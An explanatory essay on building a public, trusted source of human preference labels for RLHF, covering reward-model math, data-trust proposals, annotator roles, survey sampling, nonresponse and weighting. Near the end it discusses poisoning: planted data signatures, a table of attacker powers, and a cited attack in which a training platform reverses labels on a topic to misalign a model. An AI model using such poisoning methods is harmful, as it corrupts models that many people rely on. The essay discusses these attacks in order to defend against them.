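# Designing a trusted public source of human feedback data for training AI

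## What human feedback data does and why a public source has been proposed

Human feedback data records people's judgments about the answers that AI systems produce. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to shape a model's behavior after a first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. That stage gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but it also leaves the model liable to reproduce anything in the text, including harmful material, so developers then train it to be helpful, accurate and restrained. Because nobody has managed to define those qualities in a formula, developers ask people to recognize them in the model's answers. They then use these judgments to train the model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

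Private companies hold most of this data. Several groups of researchers have proposed a public source instead. This institution would collect human judgments and supply them to many developers and researchers on published terms. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on how a single judgment affects training.

### From one label to a trained model

A preference label is one person's judgment of which of two or more AI answers to the same prompt is best. The prompt and its answers together are called a comparison. The person judging, called an annotator, may be a paid contractor, a survey respondent or a volunteer.

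The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example from February 2025 in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Two leading chatbots received the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Answer A was in neat rhyming couplets about a fish that finds new joys in a small bowl. Answer B rhymed loosely and played on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. An annotator who prefers A clicks on it, and that click is the label. Neither poem is the correct answer, and developers use preferences mostly where they have no right answer to check against. They rely on people being able to pick the better of two poems far more easily than they can write a good one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers usually reduce the reply to a plain choice before training.

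To get from clicks to something a computer can optimize, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 in favor of A gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

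The scores come from a reward model, which developers train on preference labels to predict which answers people will prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, describes the standard method. A developer takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole model until the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. Suppose the model currently scores A 1 point higher than B. The penalty is then 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B. A label for A pulls on the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B with a strength of 0.73. So a mistaken click on a comparison that the reward model already gets right pulls it harder than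 a correct click does.

The developer then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Annotators never see these answers, but the trained model still picks up their habits, including unwanted ones such as a liking for long answers or flattery. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, so it depends on them just as much.

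The formula cannot show why 27% of the labels went to B. Everyone might waver and pick A about three times in four, or 73% of people might firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. The labels would be the same, and the reward model would give each answer a single score in both cases. This hardly matters for goldfish poems, but it matters a great deal for answers about abortion or immigration, where averaging hides a real minority.

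### How developers get labels in 2026

The oldest way to get human feedback data is to contract with a data vendor. Lambert describes a smaller contract, of about $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases, and the buyer expects to throw away much of the early data. Demand exceeds supply, so vendors favor famous customers and those with large budgets. Vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

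Users supply labels too, often without thinking of themselves as annotators. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Visitors to the public website Arena compare answers from different models. Arena also sells this kind of testing to companies. According to Lambert's lecture, it reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling the testing.

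In recent years, AI models have begun to give many of the labels. A human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, by Lambert's estimate for 2026, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's *Lecture 7* calls AI feedback the eventual default. AI feedback often relies on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write rules, such as one requiring truthfulness, and a model decides which of two answers fits the rules better. Newer systems use rubrics, which are checklists for a particular prompt that a model then marks. Some tasks need no human or AI judge because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether every sentence in a poem starts with the letter g.

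The public can influence the written principles as well as the labels. OpenAI collected people's preferences about model behavior and compared them with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. The company itself decided which of the resulting changes to make, adopting some and deferring or rejecting others. It also released the dataset.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but share the same bias. Collecting more labels reduces the noise but not a shared bias. Some researchers therefore send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Developers also still check AI judges against human judgment. Academic experiments find that AI labels perform about as well as human labels in training, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.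 They may know something that the published experiments miss. Lambert also allows that the value could come from the prompts people write or the traces they leave as users, rather than from their labels. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus, but that phrase covers labels from both people and AI models.

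Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they lack the data. Lambert found that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In his lecture, he says "very few" open models have been released this way, and in both texts he names the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA as the closest example. AI labs also rarely publish their instructions to annotators. OpenAI published those for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy. A company can therefore publish a good description of how its model should behave without outsiders being able to trace how that description affected the labels and, through them, the model.

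### Gate the data or open it

Proposals for a shared source take two approaches. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes controlling access through a national public data trust, with a board of trustees managing training data on the public's behalf. The trust would hold internet text and annotators' feedback. Commercial developers would pay a share of their revenue to license the data, and the money would go to the artists, websites and others whose work is used to train the models. To obtain feedback, the trust would work with labor platforms and workers' collectives so that each worker could choose to place labels in the trust. The government could require reluctant platforms to take part.

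Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their plan needs a lot of political will and could go wrong in several ways. Companies might lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off individual data holders. A government that fully funded the trust might steer it toward the ruling party's interests, so Chan and colleagues suggested insulating it the way central banks are insulated and giving it income from the licenses. Verification would be expensive, since the trust would have to confirm that a developer trained on the trust's data and nothing else. One method they proposed was to plant secret signatures in the data, inputs that make a trained model give a recognizable output. This is a benign form of poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change a model's behavior. Secret signatures are hard to reconcile with a source whose appeal is that outsiders can inspect it,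 and Chan and colleagues doubted whether any signature method meets all their requirements.

They also foresaw that data from AI models might weaken the trust's bargaining power. Given the prices above, this has largely happened for preference labels. A public source in 2026 could hardly force developers to negotiate by withholding human labels. It would have to offer something they cannot make cheaply themselves, such as evidence about what a whole population thinks, in a form critics can check.

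The 2023 plan by Chan and colleagues made an exception for data that improves safety, such as preference labels for harmlessness, and would have made it freely available. Everyone benefits from safer systems whether or not they paid, so each company has a reason to let the others bear the cost.

*The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025) observes that the leading laboratories collect most feedback and keep it closed. It proposes an open alternative, drawing on precedents in open-source software, citizen science and peer production, the kind of volunteer effort behind Wikipedia. People would use a specialized model and correct it, and their corrections would both improve that model for them and go into a general open pool. This feedback loop is meant to overcome the design's main obstacle, which is keeping contributors and model builders interested for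 years. The design's weakness as a trusted public source is that people who volunteer feedback because they like a tool are an opt-in sample, and nobody knows how they differ from everyone else.

The online book *Data Flywheels and Public AI* develops a similar plan in more practical detail, with informed consent, pseudonyms and a right to withdraw data where possible. Its *Introduction* discusses the risk that private laboratories will simply take the shared data if it proves useful, and proposes letting contributors state what others may do with each item, such as using it to test models but not to train them. Because these preferences bind only those who choose to respect them, the chapter *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* considers enforceable contracts, which might let contributors set a price or withhold their data. But for an institution that wants developers to use its labels, uptake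 by private laboratories would be a success, and the main question would be who pays for the work.

### Why developers might decline

Labels may not suit a developer's needs even if they are free. Developers want judgments on answers from the model they are training, or at least from closely related models, because each model has its own tendencies and faults. Lambert reports research finding that such "on-policy" data works better for RLHF than popular datasets that pool answers from many models. Developers would therefore learn little about a new model's mistakes from a public collection of labels on last year's chatbots.

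A public source could respond by working as vendors do. It would accept pairs of answers from a developer's current model, send them to its own annotators, return the labels within weeks and publish everything after a delay. This would cover the developer's outputs without letting the developer choose the annotators. However, the developer would choose the comparisons, which can slant a dataset just as the choice of annotators can. The arrangement is also only an analogy with vendors and has not been tested. The on-policy objection is much weaker when the data is for testing finished models, since testers need labels on the outputs of many models anyway.

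Labels also go out of date because people change their minds. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during labeling and afterward, and that they depend on how someone frames the choice. People may judge a political joke differently after an election. The remedy, familiar from opinion polling, is to date every label, repeat some of the old comparisons each year and retire those on which opinion has changed. The source then becomes a permanent operation that needs ongoing funding, which is much harder to secure than funding for a dataset.

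The most serious worry is concentration. If many developers train on the same labels, a single error, captured board or successful attack affects all of their models at once, whereas a failure in one private collection at least leaves the others unaffected. Chan and colleagues list specific ways a trust could be captured. To guard against capture by companies, they propose disclosure of who funds the board, strict conflict-of-interest rules for its members and regular oversight by independent civil-society organizations. Openness may help with plain errors. Chan and colleagues expect that publishing safety data would let more people look for problems in it, and the same reasoning extends to a public collection of labels. Developers could also mix public labels with their own, or compare the two and investigate the differences. These measures would not remove the worry, so a public source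 has to be more secure and more independent than any private collection it replaces, because more depends on it.

### What annotators are for

All of this holds only if it matters who the annotators are. Whether it does depends on why anyone should listen to them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons that developers tend to conflate.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, using 75% as a soft threshold. If the aim is to copy the designers, a representative sample would be pointless, because the best annotators are people who think like them.

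When annotators serve as a source of evidence, they know something that the designers do not. Coyne divides this role according to what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a medication dose is right, expertise matters, and a few pharmacists would do better than a random sample of the public. If the question is who might be harmed by an answer, a wide range of experience matters more than matching the population's exact proportions. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the answer is the community's own opinion, and a representative sample is the natural way to measure it.

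In the authority role, annotators have standing to decide. They resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and designers owe their verdict some deference even when the designers disagree with it. Because nobody elected the annotators, their claim to be heard rests mostly on random and representative selection. A skewed sample therefore undermines their right to decide at all, whereas in the evidence role it produces a wrong measurement that weighting might partly repair.

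| Role | An example from Coyne | Whom to recruit | Does disagreement among annotators suggest error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat crude words from popular songs? | A representative sample | No |
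| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | A random, representative sample | No |

Developers commonly check annotators by comparing their answers with one another's or with the designers' own. When the aim is to learn what the public thinks, those checks remove the people whose dissent the sample was supposed to capture. Gold questions, which have a known correct answer and test whether annotators are paying attention, are still legitimate if the answer is beyond dispute, but they screen people by their political views if the "correct" answer is an opinion.

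Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate kinds of question, and a public source should follow that advice. It would add little on tone and has no special competence on dosages. The strongest case for it is that it can measure contested preferences. Its claim to authority is weaker, because on Coyne's account developers must consent to that authority. A company could buy representative labels, discard the ones it dislikes and still advertise its model as the people's choice. It would then avoid some of the blame while keeping all of the control, which Coyne compares to "agency laundering".

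### The example source and its tests

An example source might have 10,000 annotators who each give 50 labels, for a total of 500,000. If five different people judge each comparison (an overlap of five), the labels cover 100,000 comparisons. At Lambert's prices, the labels would cost from $500,000 to $5 million or more, not including the expense of recruiting people at random. The same number of AI labels would cost under $5,000.

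Five labels per comparison smooth out some noise. If the true gap between two answers is 1, a single label favors the better-liked answer 73% of the time, and a majority of five independent labels does so about 88% of the time. But five people are too few to represent the population. With random assignment, 59% of the comparisons would have no annotator from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The example source can therefore be representative only in its pool of 10,000 and in patterns across many comparisons.

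Whether developers and the public should trust such a source depends on five properties. Researchers have tested some of them on AI training data. For the others, the best evidence comes from opinion surveys and official statistics.

- Representative: the people who answer resemble the population on the opinions at issue, and not merely in age and sex.
- Honestly labeled: a real person read both answers and reported a judgment of their own, without clicking at random or handing the task to a chatbot.
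- Hard to poison: someone who controls a modest number of annotators cannot use them to change how the trained models behave.
- Independent: neither the developers who use the labels nor the government that may fund them can pick the questions, drop inconvenient annotators or hold back results.
- Checkable: outsiders can confirm the other four from published records. This test pulls against two of its neighbors, since detailed records can expose individual annotators to pressure and can show an attacker which behavior passes as normal.

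## Sampling theory: whom to ask and what nonresponse does

A sample represents a particular population, so the designers of a public source have to choose one before they recruit anybody. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting labels is enough like running a survey that AI developers should borrow survey research methods. They leave the choice of population to later work, though they note it could be the models' regular users or the people the models affect.

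### Users, citizens or the world

Sampling from a model's users, as a developer naturally would, raises three problems for a public source. Companies hold the lists of users, so they could decide whom the source reaches. The sample would also miss people who are affected by the models but never open a chatbot, such as a job applicant whose letter a model screens. Finally, the source would have to decide whether a person who uses a chatbot fifty times a day should count fifty times.

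The residents of a country are easier to sample. In the United States, survey firms draw addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). They can then compare the sample's makeup with census figures. A national population also suits political questions, because annotators' claim to authority on them rests on citizens having an equal say. But a national sample always leaves some people out. Pew, an American polling organization, surveys only in English and Spanish, and only adults living outside institutions, which excludes prisoners and teenagers.

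No list of the world's people exists to sample from. If a source with 10,000 annotators gave everyone an equal chance of selection, about 3,500 would come from India and China and about 400 from the United States, and few developers would train on that mix without adjusting it. The source could more sensibly start with national samples and publish each one separately. A developer that wanted a global average would then have to say how much weight it gave each country.

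Existing annotator pools match none of these populations. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) puts the typical pool at about 1,000 people, mostly from rich Western countries. Eckman and colleagues describe annotators as mostly from the Global South, and report that 22% of InstructGPT's labelers were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Each description may be right for some vendors.

### Five places where error enters

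Survey researchers use a scheme called total survey error to sort errors by the stage at which they arise. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the scheme, and the table applies its categories to preference labels.

| Error | What goes wrong in a survey | What it looks like in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list behind the sample leaves people out | Adults without internet access never get the chance to label |
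| Sampling | The survey asks some people on the list instead of all of them | Another random draw of 10,000 annotators would give slightly different labels |
| Nonresponse | People whom the survey picked refuse or drop out | People who distrust AI ignore the invitation |
| Measurement | The recorded answer differs from what the person thinks | An annotator skims both answers and clicks the longer one |
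| Adjustment | The weights correct for the wrong things | Older volunteers count double, but they don't think like other older people |

Only sampling error reliably shrinks as the sample grows, and it shrinks more slowly than the number of labels suggests, because one person's fifty labels all reflect that person's tastes. Suppose the example source is used to estimate how often people choose the longer answer, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. By the standard formula for clustered samples, its 500,000 labels give the same precision as 500,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 145,000, labels from separate people.

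Besides carelessness, measurement error can come from how annotators interpret a question and how it is worded. For example, "better" might mean more accurate to one annotator and kinder to another. Removing inconsistent annotators, the usual remedy for unreliable labels, can also change whom the data represents. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

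Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with surveys has a limit. A pollster wants the public's exact split on each question, while a developer wants patterns that generalize to unlabeled prompts. Five labels per comparison can be enough, as long as the dataset as a whole reflects the public's views.

### What nonresponse does

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent a presidential poll to 10 million people and got about 2.4 million replies. It predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took 62% of the vote. The mailing list was skewed toward better-off people, but *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's weighting software, cites research that attributes the error mostly to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to mail back their answers.

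The size of such an error follows from a short calculation. Let r be the response rate. The population's true average is a blend of two groups:

true mean = r × (respondent mean) + (1 − r) × (nonrespondent mean)

The survey sees only the respondents. Subtracting the true mean from the respondent mean leaves

nonresponse bias = (1 − r) × (respondent mean − nonrespondent mean)

Suppose 20% of the people invited to label agree to do it, and 60% of them prefer answer A, compared with 50% of those who decline. The source would report 60%, but the true figure for everyone invited is 52%. The bias of 8 percentage points is the nonresponse rate (0.8) multiplied by the 10-point gap between the two groups.

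A low response rate causes no bias if the people who refuse have the same opinions as those who accept. If their opinions differ, raising the rate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In this example, doubling the rate to 40% while the gap stays at 10 points still leaves a bias of 6 points.

Labeling work probably attracts people with distinctive opinions. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person is more likely to agree to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. The same could happen with preference labels if people who enjoy chatbots sign up more often and also like chatty answers. In two studies that Eckman and colleagues cite, models trained on labels from different groups, such as men and women, made different predictions.

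A source can estimate how people who refused differ from those who answered by taking a small random subset of the people who refused and trying much harder to recruit them, using phone calls and better pay. Some will still refuse, but the answers of those who agree are the best available clue to what the rest think.

### Random panels and volunteers

Pew's American Trends Panel is a good guide to what careful recruitment can achieve today. Pew mails letters with money enclosed to randomly chosen households and invites the adult with the next birthday. In the survey of August 24–30, 2026, 92% of the panelists Pew sampled took part, but that figure excludes everyone lost earlier. Only 12% had responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

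With a 3% response rate, the nonresponse bias in an average is 97% of the gap between the average answer of people who respond and the average answer the others would have given. A random draw therefore doesn't guarantee that a panel is accurate. Its operators also have to show that the gap is small or that weighting has removed most of it.

Panels of this kind have still done better than volunteers. Pew Research Center (2023), in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, describes a study that gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 US adults in all, in the summer of 2021. On 28 benchmarks whose true values were known from other sources, the opt-in samples' average error was twice as large as the probability panels'. A task force of American pollsters, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, found in 2013 that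 nonprobability samples had often performed well at forecasting elections but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains", which include preferences between AI answers.

The drawback of a random panel is the cost of building it. If newly recruited annotators agreed and took part at Pew's rates, getting 10,000 of them would require letters to about 120,000 households, or about 300,000 if the source also lost panelists as Pew has over the years. Assuming $5 for each letter and the money inside, the mailing would cost between $600,000 and $1.5 million, roughly the cost of 500,000 cheap human labels. Pew then pays $5 to $20 per survey, with more for people who are hard to reach, and fifty comparisons of long answers would probably take longer than a typical survey. An opt-in supplier avoids the mailing because its volunteers have already signed up.

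A public source could keep pace with data vendors once it has a standing panel. Recruiting the panel takes months, but Pew's August survey took one week, and vendors also deliver labels in weekly batches.

### Why ten thousand volunteers can be worth 154

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far any sample's average is from the population's:

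error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

- f is the share of the population in the sample, or n / N, where n is the sample size and N the population size.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.
- ρ (rho), the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person ends up in the sample.

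To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the population whose answer the source recorded and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be each person's answer. The sample mean is the population average of R × Y divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the population mean of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation requires no assumption about how people got into the sample, only that their recorded answers are true.

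Suppose the example source takes 10,000 volunteers from the 260 million adults in the United States, with ρ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.5. Then f is about 0.0000385, √((1 − f) / f) is about 161, and the error is 0.0005 × 161 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. The effective sample size is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), or about 154, which means that a simple random sample of 154 people would have a typical error of the same size.

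Quite ordinary behavior can produce a correlation of 0.0005 between preferring A and volunteering. If the public splits evenly between A and B, it means that about 42 in every million people who prefer A volunteer, against 35 in every million who prefer B. The correlation is tiny only because almost nobody volunteers. It is still about eight times as large as under random sampling, where it would typically be about 1/√N, or 0.00006 here.

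Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't reduce the error. With 40,000 volunteers who signed up at the same relative rates, ρ would rise and the error would stay at 4 points. But the usual margin of error, which ignores bias, would fall from 1 point to half a point, so the wrong answer would look more precise. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

In a single comparison with five labels, the random error of about 22 points would hide this bias. But a reward model learns from 100,000 comparisons, and if the volunteers lean the same way in all of them, the random errors largely cancel and the bias remains.

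ρ cannot be calculated from the sample alone, because the sample contains nobody who stayed out. Meng could calculate it for the 2016 US presidential election only because the votes were counted. For people reporting a vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, enough to make a sample of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of 400. There will never be an official count of how many Americans prefer the rhyming goldfish poem. A public source could instead ask its annotators some questions whose national answers are already known and publish the errors, though a panel that does well on those questions could still be wrong about poems.

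### The vaccine surveys and the reply

Large surveys can rarely be checked against a count, but the COVID-19 vaccination campaign made this possible. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three large surveys with official records of first doses given to American adults.

| Survey | Recruitment | Typical size | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
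|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users, through their news feeds | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random households with a known email address or phone number | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel recruited by mail from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no better than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. This was partly because it underrepresented adults with no more than a high school education, who were less likely to be vaccinated. They were 39% of the population but only 21% of the sample after weighting.

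That doesn't explain the Census Bureau's error, since the Bureau did weight by education and race. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics, which the Bureau isn't allowed to ask about, and rural residence contributed. They also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel using only age and sex, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey's method. The panel's overestimate grew by 1 point, to 2, while the Facebook survey's was 11. Better weights therefore don't explain most of the panel's advantage, and the most likely explanation is careful recruitment.

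Surveys other than Facebook's were also inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found a median error of 9.8 percentage points in the vaccination rate across 34 German surveys. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% for the Facebook survey and a smaller but still large error of 14% for a designed survey about a tenth its size. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium American surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

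The Census Bureau's result matters most for a public source because that survey started with a random draw of households and still went wrong. It supports the argument in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) that a random draw is no longer enough to establish that a survey is reliable. Enns and Marshall work for a firm that sells both random and volunteer samples, but the Bureau's 14-point error is evidence independent of their claims.

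In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, designers of the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of the paper. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination but said its purpose was to spot trends and local outbreaks, which a survey can do if its bias stays fairly steady. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate correlated at 0.8 with the official ranking (1 would be perfect agreement). By that summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did.

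They also objected to using ρ as a general grade for a survey. Suppose people who want the vaccine are twice as likely to respond as people who refuse it. This causes no error before anyone has had the vaccine, but the error grows as more of the willing people get their shots, even though nobody has become more or less likely to respond. The formula also can't separate a skewed sample from untrue answers. The Axios-Ipsos question asked respondents whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine and listed the respondent as one option. This may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated, so some of that panel's advantage could come from the question's wording.

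Both sides have a point, and which one applies to preference labels depends on how the labels are used. A developer usually needs to know which answer wins. A 4-point bias leaves the winner unchanged unless the true split is within 4 points of even, so it wouldn't change the result of most comparisons. It could change the result of close ones, which are the strongest reason for having a public source. Reinhart and Tibshirani's defense also depends on the bias being steady, but a panel that is nearly unbiased on poems may be badly biased on immigration.

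### What weighting can repair

When a sample has too many people of one kind, a source can give each of them less weight. The usual method for several characteristics at once is raking, which adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats until all of them match.

Suppose that 60% of the example source's 10,000 annotators are under fifty and 60% are graduates, while in the population 50% are under fifty and 40% are graduates.

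| Group | Annotators | After matching age | After matching education | Final weighted count | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, graduate | 4,000 | 3,333 | 2,286 | 2,411 | 0.60 |
| Under 50, not a graduate | 2,000 | 1,667 | 2,400 | 2,589 | 1.29 |
| 50 or over, graduate | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,714 | 1,589 | 0.79 |
| 50 or over, not a graduate | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 3,411 | 1.71 |

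Matching education disturbs the match on age, since the two younger groups then add up to 4,686 instead of 5,000. Repeating both adjustments a few more times brings age and education into line. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else prefer answer A, then A wins with 52% in the raw sample but loses with 48% in the weighted sample.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends more heavily on fewer people. Bradley and colleagues give the standard formula for the effective sample size after weighting, n / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here that is about 8,400, a loss equivalent to 1,600 annotators. Pew's August survey lost a larger share of its sample. Its 5,166 respondents gave a margin of error of 1.6 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 3,750. The Census Bureau's weights cut 75,000 responses to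 the equivalent of about 16,000. Pew limits the loss by trimming its most extreme weights, at the risk of letting a little bias back in.

Weighting doesn't correct for a cause of nonresponse that the source hasn't measured. Suppose that in every age and education group, keen users of AI are 20% of the public but half of the volunteers. If 70% of keen users prefer A, against 45% of everyone else, the public splits evenly, but 57.5% of the volunteers prefer A. Raking on age and education still gives 57.5%, because keen users are overrepresented by the same amount in each group.

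This problem may explain why weighting often fails to make surveys more accurate. The polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies to support its statement that statistical adjustment does not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. Pew tries to get closer to the causes by weighting on party, religion, internet use, volunteering and 2024 vote, as well as the usual demographics. A public source should add how often people use AI and how they feel about it. It would need trustworthy outside estimates of both for the whole population, but the surveys that supply such estimates have nonresponse too. Eckman and colleagues also warn that some paid annotators give false personal details to protect their privacy, and weights based on those details will be wrong.

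### Copying labels to match the population

Developers can apply the same idea to training data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that duplicates labels from groups underrepresented among the annotators. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. In the paper's example, half the population is type A, who seldom find a social media post offensive, and half is type B, who often do, but two-thirds of the annotators are type A. The weights are therefore 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method includes each type A label once and each type B label twice.

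They tested this on 3,000 tweets, with both types of annotator simulated from real labels. Models trained on the unbalanced labels gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that a tweet's predicted chance of being offensive was further from the share of annotators who called it offensive. Duplication brought calibration almost back to the level of a representative pool. A standard accuracy score hardly differed between the models. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, duplication didn't help overall, though it looked promising on the tweets that divided annotators most.

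A reward model can usually pick the answer people prefer and still misjudge how strongly they prefer it, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the preference. A test that only measures how often the model picks the preferred answer could therefore miss a skewed annotator pool.

The experiment favored the method because the researchers invented the two types and knew everyone's type and the exact population shares. It also didn't use preference labels. Duplicating labels adds no new people, so three unusual type B annotators would count twice. In the example source, most comparisons have no label from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so there is nothing to copy. Weighting annotators across the whole dataset would suit that source better, with each label's penalty in training multiplied by its annotator's weight.

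### Prompts and answers need sampling too

Even a perfect sample of people can give misleading results if they judge the wrong mix of comparisons. Suppose 70% of the public prefers cautious answers to medical prompts but only 30% prefers them for programming. If a tenth of real prompts are medical and the rest are programming, people prefer caution 34% of the time. A source that collected equal numbers of each would report 50%. That 16-point error is twice as large as the one in the nonresponse example, and no choice of annotators would fix it. A reward model can learn that the two subjects differ, since the prompt is part of its input, but on subjects that are rare in its training data it has to rely on patterns learned from other subjects.

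The remedy is to sample prompts the way one samples people, by defining a population and giving each prompt a known chance of selection. The natural population is what people ask AI systems, but companies hold those records, and conversations donated by users are an opt-in sample. A source could ask its randomly recruited panelists to contribute some of their conversations and let them remove private details first, though people would still hold back their most sensitive questions.

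Random selection would yield few comparisons on rare but important subjects. If 2% of prompts are political, 100,000 comparisons would include only 2,000 political ones. The source could raise that to 20,000 of the 100,000 and give each a weight of 0.1 in any overall figure, much as Pew interviews extra Asian Americans and then weights them back to their share of the population. This would provide ten times as much evidence on politics with a modest loss of overall precision, to that of about 83,000 randomly selected comparisons.

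Candidate answers are harder to sample, because annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. If every pair has one long, friendly answer and one short, curt one, it's impossible to tell from the labels whether people like length or friendliness. If both answers to a question about gun control make the same assumptions, people who reject those assumptions will still pick one, and their label will count as approval. The source should therefore draw answers from several models, record which model wrote each, and add answers written by people with opposing views where the models all give similar answers.

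The source should also assign comparisons to annotators at random. If annotators could choose their own topics, the people with the strongest feelings about abortion would label most of the abortion prompts, so the labelers would be self-selected even if the panel had been recruited perfectly. Similarly, a developer that submits its own model's answers could choose which ones to send. The source could reduce this risk by asking for a full day's output and selecting the answers itself.

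## Deliberately false labels: theory and laboratory experiments

So far, we have assumed that annotators report what they really think. Weighting doesn't correct deliberately false labels, and unlike random mistakes, an attacker's false labels all push in the same direction. The number of false labels needed to change a model depends on the attacker's goal and what they can control.

### What an attacker can control

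| Power | Who would have it at the example source |
|---|---|
| Give false labels on whatever comparisons arrive | Any annotator |
| Direct many annotators at once | A company, government or campaign that pays people or runs fake accounts |
| Write prompts or answers, or add whole comparisons | Users who donate conversations, and developers who submit their models' answers |
| Read the whole dataset and change any label | Staff with access to the database, or someone who hacks it |

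*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) examines an attack by the platform that runs the training. The platform has full access and reverses the labels on a chosen topic before it trains the reward model. Many of the alarming results in this field involve attackers who, like this one, have far more power than an ordinary annotator.

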